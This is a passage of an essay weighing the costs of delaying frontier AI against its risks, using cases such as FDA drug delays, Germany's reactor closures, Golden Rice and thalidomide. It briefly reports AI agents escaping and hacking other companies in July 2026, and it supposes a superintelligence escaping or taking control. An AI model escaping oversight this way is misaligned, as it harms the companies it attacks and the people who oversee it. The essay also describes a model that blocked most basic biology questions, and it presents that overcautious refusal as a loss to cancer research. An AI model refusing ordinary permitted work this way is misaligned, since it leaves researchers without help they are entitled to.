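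*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website by Tabarrok and Daniel Klein, describes a hypothetical boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes him gravely ill, television reporters film him in hospital and interview his parents. If he dies for lack of a drug that the FDA is still reviewing, his parents may never hear of the drug. Officials therefore have good reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a useful one. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalls that his team was ready to recommend human insulin for approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If something went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

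The libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute makes the same point in *Deadly Overcaution*, asking how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow.

The argument doesn't always favour speed. Tabarrok relies on calculations by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who weighed the harm of approving drugs that don't work against the harm of rejecting drugs that do. The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug. They thought the best figure was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills almost everyone with an advanced case. For prostate cancer they put it at 1.2 percent, which means the FDA was slightly too lenient.

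The same reasoning gives mixed results for AI. Montazerhodjat and Lo can be lenient about pancreatic cancer because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. A failed superintelligence could kill healthy people as well, so their method would call for a much stricter standard. Tabarrok also argues that approving a bad drug is easier to correct than rejecting a good one, because doctors notice the harm and the drug can be withdrawn, whereas a rejected drug is usually forgotten. With superintelligence, delay could be the easier mistake to correct. A government can end a delay, though too late for people who have died in the meantime, but nobody could withdraw an AI that had killed everyone. Tabarrok's argument applies much better to ordinary medical software, whose mistakes doctors can see and fix.

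It also suggests that officials who respond only to blame may be too strict about small, visible harms and too relaxed about a catastrophe. An official who approves a chatbot that gives an identifiable patient fatal advice can expect a public hearing, but no one would be left to hold a hearing if an official allowed an AI that killed everyone.

### Identified and statistical victims

Psychologists call victims we can name or picture "identified victims" and the rest "statistical victims." In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause slightly more preventable deaths.

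In a 2007 paper called *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people give more to help one identified person than to help many people described by statistics. They paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity for hungry children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. When the researchers taught people about this bias, donations to Rokia fell and donations to the millions did not rise.

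The effect may be weaker than that. A 2016 review of such experiments found a very small average effect, and a replication of the 2007 study with about a thousand people found none. These results don't undermine Tabarrok's argument, because an official who fears a hearing will prefer delay regardless of how the public feels about statistics.

If people do neglect statistical victims, we should expect them to neglect the victims of a future AI catastrophe at least as much as the victims of delay. A girl who would die in such a catastrophe in 2035 is probably at school today, and nobody thinks of her as a victim. A cancer patient can be identified now, even though nobody can tell whether earlier AI would have saved her. An accelerationist who holds up her photograph is using the same bias toward identifiable victims that people who make the invisible graveyard argument warn about. Cautious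 people do something similar when they tell vivid stories about the end of the world. Estimates of how many people would die with faster or slower AI development are a better guide than photographs or stories.

### Consent to a shared risk

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient can agree to a dangerous operation or refuse it. Quinn thought that having this choice is part of what makes a person's body hers. If others could injure or kill her whenever they stood to gain more than she would lose, she would have no real say over her body. Nobody can choose superintelligence only for themselves, so anyone who chose it would also be choosing it for everyone who would have refused.

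But a rule against endangering people without their consent would forbid far too much. Pedestrians never agreed to let ambulances drive through red lights, but most accept it because the risk is tiny, they may need an ambulance themselves, and they can vote for politicians who would change the rules. By contrast, many experts put the risk from superintelligence at several percent, and no electorate has voted to accept it.

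Accelerationists can reply that delay is imposed on people too. A man dying of motor neurone disease did not agree to wait, and he can't opt out of a pause any more than his neighbour can opt out of superintelligence. They are right about this, so a lack of consent can't decide the question by itself. Foot's distinction still makes the neighbour's objection somewhat stronger, because we normally need his permission to endanger him, but we don't need the dying man's permission to refuse to endanger others for his sake. The neighbour's objection weakens as the risk falls. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in a billion, the dying man would have much more reason to complain about waiting than his neighbour would about going ahead.

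T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers a way to compare such complaints. It holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Scanlon compares people's objections one by one and does not add up many small ones to outweigh a large one. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must free him, however many people are watching.

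This method could favor the dying man. The middle estimate of 3.7 million deaths from a one-year delay is about 6 percent of the people who die in a year. Suppose, then, that the delay takes away a 6 percent chance that he will live another thirty years, which is 1.8 years of expected life. If the delay also cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a child with 75 years ahead of her gains 0.75 years of expected life. By this method, his objection to the delay is stronger than her objection to going ahead, even though the delay would save an expected 82 million lives and lead to 3.7 million deaths.

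Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects in this way or what actually happens to them. If we compare outcomes, a child who dies in a catastrophe loses 75 years and the man who waits in vain loses 30, so her objection is stronger. But a principle that gave such weight to every possible death would also forbid ambulances to hurry, since they might kill someone on the way. A contractualist could also argue that dying because of someone else's gamble is worse than dying because nobody helped in time, which again favours the child.

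So contractualism does not clearly support or oppose delay. It does show why it is not enough to tell the dying man that delay has better results overall. He can ask why his own objection should give way, and anyone who supports a delay needs an answer.

### Emma Pierson

Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has more to lose from delay than most people who support it. The Atlantic published her essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* on 21 June 2026, when she was 35. At 20 she had learned that she carried a mutation that greatly increases the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Carriers like her have a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries, which caused immediate menopause.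 Dario Amodei mentored her when she was a student hoping to use AI to detect cancer.

Pierson nevertheless hoped for delays, and even for GPT-6 to disappoint. One reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, because of the medical bottlenecks that Javorsky also describes. She thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. But she writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were all it did. Her main worry is that society is unprepared for everything else it would do. Her example is Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Days later, after a government order restricted who could use the model, Anthropic shut it down.

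According to a summary by AI Brief, *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would wait longer for medical advances if that gave society time to deal with problems such as unemployment, inequality, surveillance and war.

Andreessen's complaint about insulated experts does not fit her. By the standard of his manifesto, she supports a form of murder, and she might be one of the victims. She has thought about what a cure would mean for people like her and wants one, but has decided that other things matter more at present. People may die because of that choice, and she may be wrong, but her essay gives no sign of callousness. Someone who wanted AI stopped to protect their own job and never thought about the patients would be callous. So would an executive who accepted a 10 percent risk of killing everyone without thinking about the people who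 would die.

But her example doesn't prove that delay is right. She can accept a higher risk of cancer for herself, but not on behalf of a woman whose cancer has already spread. She also gives up less than it may seem, because she doubts the cure would arrive in time. And some of the reasons in AI Brief's summary are weaker grounds for accepting deaths than the risk of extinction. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people's fears about AI are really about losing agency and purpose, which a cure would not restore. Teslo opens with a general's remark that death is not the worst of evils. That may be true, but it is easier to say when one is healthy. Anyone who wants a delay to protect people's sense of purpose has to explain why that is worth several million lives.

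### How caution could answer the charge

David Meyer asked in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian* (2023) whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Few people were, but that only partly answers the charge of callousness, because a limit on general-purpose models would delay some treatments even if its supporters didn't want it to.

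Supporters of a delay should therefore publish an estimate, with a range, of how many deaths it would cause, and explain why they expect it to save more lives than that. They should revise the estimate as drug trial results come in, and say what evidence would make them end the delay. Opponents will quote the number against them, but patients will be able to see what they are being asked to give up and dispute the reasons.

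People who worry about AI should also speed up medical help that is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* is a start. In it, Javorsky discusses how AI could help with drug development and clinical trials and reduce medical bureaucracy. Campaigners could ask for public money for this work in the same bill that limits frontier AI. Companies that block biology questions from the public could allow them from approved cancer laboratories. People who worry about AI could also support faster approval of ordinary medicines, where Tabarrok's argument is strongest and a mistake can't kill everyone. If they oppose that too, critics may fairly suspect that they care too little about the sick.

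Accelerationists should be just as open about the people they put at risk, and say what chance of killing everyone they would accept to get cures a year earlier. Barnett gives figures that begin to answer this, but Andreessen gives none.

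## When has caution about technology been a real failing?

Techno-optimists are right that cautious people have sometimes caused many deaths by holding back a useful technology. Governments and companies have also ignored sound warnings, and some of those mistakes killed far more people. Comparing such cases gives some idea of when caution has gone too far.

### Germany's reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and an estimated 250,000 Germans marched against nuclear power in the following weeks. By May the German government had decided to close eight of the country's 17 reactors immediately and the rest by 2022.

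Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how closing nuclear reactors affected the country's air pollution. They trained a computer model on hourly records from German power stations and used it to predict what each station would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Fossil fuels replaced most of the lost electricity, and hard coal stations produced 32 percent more than they otherwise would have. The economists estimated that the extra pollution caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, and that the phase-out's total cost to society was $12 billion a year.

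Jarvis and colleagues lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version they published in 2022. Most of it still comes from deaths, so the death toll may be lower too. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, also admits that the benefits, fewer accidents and less radioactive waste, are hard to measure. But they would have to be very large to outweigh the harm. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl disaster would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. If the figure of 1,100 deaths a year is right, the closures saved lives on balance only if they prevented an accident on that scale about every four years. Even if Chernobyl's true toll was ten times higher, they would have had to prevent one every 36 years.

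Critics of the policy object that Germany closed its reactors before its coal stations. A defender can correctly say that coal killed these people and that Germany could have closed the coal stations first, but this doesn't answer the objection. The policy was still popular, with 81 percent support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people find a nuclear accident easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal station. Like Hursthouse's phobic, who fears the wrong things, the Germans feared reactors too much and soot too little.

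The evidence about Japan, which also shut down its reactors, is weaker. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that the shutdown raised electricity prices, so people used less heating and more of them died in very cold weather. It concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. HumanProgress' *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle* repeats the paper's figure of 1,280 deaths in four years. But a research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) puts the accident's toll slightly higher than that, at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The shutdown's toll is the larger one only if the paper's estimate is extrapolated to the whole country, and the abstract of *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021)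 leaves out the comparison. The evacuation was also a precaution, so most of the deaths being compared came from efforts to avoid radiation.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated India's losses from the delay in introducing the rice. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* gives the result as 1,424,000 years of life lost since 2002. If all of those years were lost through the deaths of children who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, that would mean about 24,000 deaths.

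The estimate assumes that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002. Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, call that claim "silly" in Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). As late as 2017, the institute developing the rice said it still had to breed suitable varieties and show that they improved people's vitamin A levels. Stone had earlier reported in The Ecologist's *Golden rice* that the best varieties yielded less than otherwise identical rice, and that nobody had submitted them for approval. Many families whose children lack vitamin A have no land to grow rice on. The Philippines had meanwhile halved vitamin A deficiency among children through ordinary nutrition programmes.

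Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Regulators assessed each insertion of the new genes separately, which made it very expensive to develop several versions in parallel. The economists also point out that they had studied India, where the deficiency persisted and domestic opposition kept the government from considering the rice. This is a good answer about India, but it does not justify the 2002 date. Regulation and biology both slowed the breeding, and nobody knows how much of the delay each caused.

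The later ban in the Philippines is a clearer example of excessive caution. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia had found Golden Rice safe to eat by 2018, and the Philippines approved it for planting in 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit at the request of Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others. *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Pulta, 2024) reports that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects, good or bad. They also halted all new applications for genetically modified crops until the government improved its risk assessments. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local version, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

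In April 2026, Philippine regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes such crops. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG wants this rice suspended too. MASIPAG argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which "techno-fixes" don't cure. It may be right about the cause, but children who lack iron now need it before wages rise.

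### Heart drugs and Covid volunteers

The standard example of deaths from slow drug approval involves beta blockers, which slow the heart. European doctors had several to choose from in the 1970s, but the FDA did not approve one for preventing deaths after a heart attack until November 1981. Louis Lasagna, who ran a centre at Tufts University that studied drug development, estimated that a seven-year delay had caused as many as 119,000 American deaths.

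The figure of 119,000 deaths is based on the assumption that the evidence was already good enough in about 1974. The Norwegian trial that showed timolol cut deaths among heart attack survivors by 39 percent was not published until April 1981, and the FDA approved the drug for this use within the year. Practolol, an earlier drug used in Europe, damaged some patients' eyes and bowels, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Faster approval would probably have saved many Americans, but it would also have injured some, and 119,000 is closer to the most deaths the delay could have caused than to a best estimate.

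Regulators also passed up a possible way to test Covid vaccines sooner. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed this in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. No regulator used such a trial to approve a Covid vaccine. Moderna designed its vaccine in January 2020, but the large conventional trials didn't produce results until November. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, so having them even a few weeks earlier could have saved many lives.

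It is hard to justify refusing willing adults a place in Covid challenge studies because of the risk to themselves. Healthy people in their twenties faced a lower risk of death than kidney donors do. But the scientific objections were better. Researchers needed months to prepare the virus and find a safe dose, and tests on young volunteers could not show whether a vaccine protected 80-year-olds. Factories could make only a limited number of doses anyway. Britain began the first Covid challenge study in 2021, after it had approved vaccines, and none of the 36 young volunteers became seriously ill. The stronger criticism is that governments did not start preparing in February 2020, when it would have cost little and kept the option of a study open.

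### Thalidomide, lead and the ozone layer

In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company contacted her about fifty times to hurry her. She worried at first about nerve damage, but late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only about 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where the company had handed out samples.

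Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects when she first turned the application down, so luck played a part. But her decision was sound given what she knew. Patients had other sleeping pills, so waiting did them little harm, and the company could have ended the delay by producing good data. Congress responded to the scandal in 1962 with a law that made companies prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Kelsey's decision was good, but it led to rules that may have been too strict for other drugs, perhaps including beta blockers.

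Caution about leaded petrol came far too late. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1924, several workers who made it went mad and died, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead would slowly poison people in cities. The industry replied that nobody had proved any harm to the public. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

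Governments did better with CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in fridges and spray cans. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first credible warning to 1974, when chemists predicted that the gases would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty at first only halved production, but governments tightened it as the evidence improved and substitutes appeared, and they gave poor countries more time and money to comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2100.

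### The pause that ended at Asilomar

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. The rules required stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier, and they still prohibited a few kinds. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence suggested the danger was small. Patients began to receive insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982.

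James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and came to regret it as an overreaction. Even if he was right, the letter did little damage, because the pause lasted about seven months and researchers could gradually free themselves from the rules that followed. But the biologists had an easier task than anyone who wants to pause frontier AI, because they were a small group funded largely by public grants, with no products to sell or investors to satisfy.

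### How many alarms were false?

Hansen and Tickner tried to count the cases in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from a few authors who thought regulators too cautious, and accepted only four. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unclear. One of the real risks was acid rain, which a US government review found in 1996 had damaged mountain forests. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had called it almost harmless.

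The four genuine false alarms were a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, a maize disease that never returned, and swine flu. After a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey in 1976, President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the campaign stopped, and some died from its side effects. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer. That would also have been a precaution, and the government could have reversed it before vaccinating anyone.

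Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". They have shown that critics of regulation often choose bad examples, but we cannot tell from their count how common excessive caution is, because it uses the very strict definition of a false positive in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Regulators must have acted, and scientists must later have had high confidence that the suspected danger did not exist. A precaution against a small but real danger never counts, however many people the precaution kills. Germany's nuclear phase-out would therefore not qualify, since reactors can melt down. The definition also excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine, because no government banned the vaccine, although frightened parents left their children unprotected.

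Hansen and Tickner defend precaution about American nuclear power by citing nuclear power's waste and expense, and by noting that reactor orders were falling before the Three Mile Island accident. They report the objection that America then burned more fossil fuel, but do not weigh the resulting deaths. Their claim that false alarms are rarer than missed warnings also relies on a biased comparison, because the agency chose the missed warnings in its earlier volume as examples of failure. A fair comparison would need a random sample of decisions.

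The agency argued in that earlier volume that societies tend to neglect the harm from inaction because it is vague and distant, while the costs of prevention are immediate and clear. Tabarrok's invisible graveyard implies the opposite bias. Both can be right about different people, since a petrol company notices what it would lose by removing lead, while a drug official notices the blame they would face for approving a harmful drug.

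### The precautionary principle and its critics

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle*, 2024). This weak version removes an excuse for doing nothing but does not specify when to act. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. The Philippine court started from the weak version but ended up treating uncertainty as a reason for a ban. Greenpeace says the ban lasts until there is "proof of safety".

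The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing. Allowing nuclear power risks an accident and banning it risks deaths from coal, so the principle rules out both. It seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. This is a convincing objection to any rule that ignores how likely and how large each danger is. But Sunstein also defends special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider the costs and do not create an equally bad risk. His position therefore does not support rejecting all caution about superintelligence.

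Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly through trial and error, by noticing what goes wrong and fixing it, and that the wealth this produces helps them survive surprises. If people may try only what is guaranteed against error, they never learn how to prevent errors. Barnett's argument about aeroplanes and anaesthetics is similar, and both arguments fail where people might not survive the first error. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already raised this objection about nuclear power. Trial and error also works badly when the people running the trial deny the error, as they did for decades with leaded petrol.

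The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that a reader quoted in a discussion of Andreessen's manifesto. Deutsch argues that past civilisations failed because they knew too little and were too poor to cope, so caution about innovation only made them more vulnerable. He adds that our own knowledge and wealth may also be inadequate. He concludes that a truly cautious society would choose innovation, the policy that "would always have been salutary in the past".

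Deutsch is right that standing still is dangerous, because a society that stops learning may be destroyed by something it could have prevented. But "always" is too strong, as leaded petrol shows. His argument also relies on a biased sample, because nobody would be here to record an innovation that had wiped out humanity. Past survival is therefore weak evidence about inventions that could do so. A society can also keep innovating in medicine, energy and AI safety while it holds back one kind of system.

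In the same discussion, the reader quotes the writer Matt Ridley, who says the European Union's version of the precautionary principle considers a new technology's hazards but not its benefits, and so protects older technologies that are more dangerous. That describes coal and nuclear power in Germany well, but it is unfair to official policy. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 tells regulators to compare the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, and to review their measures as the science develops. Critics can fairly ask how often regulators do this. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much proof, which may be true of some opponents but doesn't answer Sunstein's argument.

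### What separated bad caution from good

Germany had the means to estimate how many people would die from burning more coal, and it closed the reactors anyway. Kelsey did not need a calculation to see that Americans could manage without another sleeping pill. Failing to consider what people will lose through caution is therefore a strong sign that the caution is mistaken, and this applies to frontier AI with little change. Estimates for AI will be much less accurate, though, so a campaigner whose figure later proves wrong need not have been timid or callous.

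Some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Farmers can stop planting Golden Rice if it disappoints them, although its genes might spread to other rice first. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so waiting for complete proof of harm would have allowed damage that nobody could quickly repair. Mistakes with AI could be of either kind. A company can withdraw a bad medical chatbot, but it could not withdraw a superintelligence that had taken control. Cautious decisions can also be hard to reverse. Germany could not easily reopen reactors once it had begun to dismantle them.

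Good restrictions also gave people a way to end them. Kelsey wanted particular data, and the biologists at Asilomar could do safer experiments to learn about riskier ones. No experiment can make it certain that a crop will never do harm. It is harder to decide what evidence should end a restriction on frontier AI, because researchers may learn little about a much stronger system from a weak one that behaves well. PauseAI's demand for provably safe AI may be as impossible to meet as a demand for certainty about a crop. But it would be just as unreasonable to make cautious people wait for a disaster to prove them right. Developers and regulators would have to agree beforehand on what evidence is good enough, as the geneticists did, with much more at stake if they set the standard too low.

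It also matters who bears the consequences. Children breathed lead without sharing in the profits, and those who might have benefited from Golden Rice had no say in the court case. The Covid volunteers, however, were willing to take the risk themselves, which makes refusing them look worse. Few of the people who decide about frontier AI are dying patients or farmers in Malawi, which is a reason to distrust both sides when they call a risk acceptable. It also gives patients and people in poor countries a claim to be heard before anyone decides for them.

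## How can the mean between timidity and recklessness be found?

Almost everyone who argues about the pace of AI claims to have found the sensible middle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that building AI too fast is reckless, that not building it deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic has "sought a middle way". The AI Futures Project thinks he would slow AI far too little, but it also wants superintelligence eventually. Barnett wants to speed AI up, but he would accept a year's delay for a large enough gain in safety. Each of them can point to people who want more restraint and people who want less, so a critic can fairly ask what use the doctrine of the mean is.

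A company can even make its position look moderate by choosing which extremes to compare it with. If it announces that it will train its next model in ten months instead of eight, it can point to e/acc on one side and a global ban on the other.

The critic is right that looking moderate proves nothing. But Aristotle's mean does not depend on other people's opinions. He listed ways fear and confidence go wrong, such as being about the wrong thing, at the wrong time or in the wrong amount, and people can check a position for those mistakes.

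### Four questions for any position

Supporters of any policy should be able to say what harm it would cause as well as what harm it would prevent, counting both the patients who would die waiting and the risk of a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends looking for hidden harms through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. People who try this often find that their plan is less likely to work than they thought, or has side effects they had overlooked. The method is better at exposing bad plans than at confirming good ones, since a long story can be convincing but very unlikely.

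People on both sides should also say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who wants a pause could name the test results that would persuade them to end it, and someone who opposes one could name the kind of accident that would make them support it. An accelerationist who had written in 2025 that he would reconsider if AI agents escaped and hacked other companies would have had to do so in July 2026, when that happened.

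A third question is whether the restraint is strictest where the harm would be hardest to undo, and whether anyone could lift the restraint.

Finally, do the policy's supporters let safe benefits continue? If fear of superintelligence leads someone to block software that reads mammograms, they are applying that fear to the wrong technology, even if it is well founded. Likewise, someone who says AI should move fast to help the sick should care about clinics and drug trials, not only larger models.

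People can answer all these questions well and still be wrong because they misjudge the danger. But a bad answer reveals a fault even to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### The reversal test

People often prefer things as they are just because they are that way. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006) and describe some evidence for it. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire, then offered to swap it for the other. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but roughly 90 percent kept what they had. They may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be a mistake. A survey of electricity customers in California is harder to explain that way. Some had reliable service, while others had more power cuts and lower bills. When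 researchers offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 percent of each group chose the one they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

Bostrom and Ord were writing about medical ways to make people more intelligent. Many people thought this would have bad consequences, even if it was safe. The reversal test is to ask such a person whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would be bad too. Anyone who says yes has to explain why the present level is the best one. Most quantities could be improved by a small change in one direction or the other, so it would be a coincidence if this one could not. Someone without an explanation probably has status quo bias.

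The same test applies to the speed of AI development. Nobody chose the present speed, which depends on chip prices, investor sentiment and the number of trained researchers. Anyone who thinks it would be a disaster for AI to arrive either a year earlier or a year later needs to explain why those forces would produce the right date. The test doesn't pose a problem for Barnett, who wants faster development, or for the AI Futures Project, which wants it slower. It is most awkward for people who consider today's pace normal and any change to it extreme, who often call themselves moderates.

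Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be a good reason to keep things as they are. Americans may be right to keep their units of measurement, although metric ones are better, because switching would be expensive. To deal with such costs, they add a second test. They imagine that a chemical in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people take a permanent treatment to cancel out the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than they originally were unless someone poisons the water again. Hardly anyone would want to do that, even among people who had opposed making anyone cleverer.

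Suppose an earthquake in Taiwan stopped the production of advanced chips and set frontier AI back by a year. Someone who opposes a one-year pause because patients would die should want governments to make up the lost year, for example by shortening safety tests. If he doesn't want that, the lost year is not his real objection to the pause. He could reasonably reply that a government pause has other drawbacks, such as smuggling or a precedent for further bans, but that is a different argument from the claim that delay kills.

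The main objection to the reversal test is that it works only for small changes. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way of passing it.

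Someone who would neither abolish today's AI nor build a superintelligence thinks that the best level for now lies somewhere between no AI and a machine that could take over the world. This view isn't suspicious, since she can hold it without believing that the present level is exactly right. Bostrom and Ord also allow people to keep things as they are if the likely losses from a change outweigh the likely gains, but they say uncertainty alone is not enough, since a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. So the reversal test can help to expose a bias about one year more or less, but people who disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all still have to argue about the danger.

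### Six positions in late 2026

Barnett wants companies to speed up for the sake of people alive today, and he says how much safety a given delay would have to add for him to accept it. Readers would also need to know what could persuade him that the risk is larger than he thinks, because that standard won't lead him to support a delay while he believes that delay adds almost no safety.

Bostrom wants developers to build quickly and then pause for some months before release. The length of the pause would depend on safety tests, so this policy adapts to evidence better than a fixed date would. The pause also comes just before release, which nobody can undo, though that would be too late if the system had already escaped.

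In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing by outsiders, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend this period. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

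Lifland and colleagues welcome the waiting period but estimate that it would achieve little. In their model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining a new model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think the model slightly underestimates this. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, Amodei's plan is more a test of whether pacing can work than a large delay, and his critics should not describe it as sacrificing the sick.

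Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei's promise to stop if he ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely would also be worth more if he named the evidence that would persuade him.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, but says there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend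 on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

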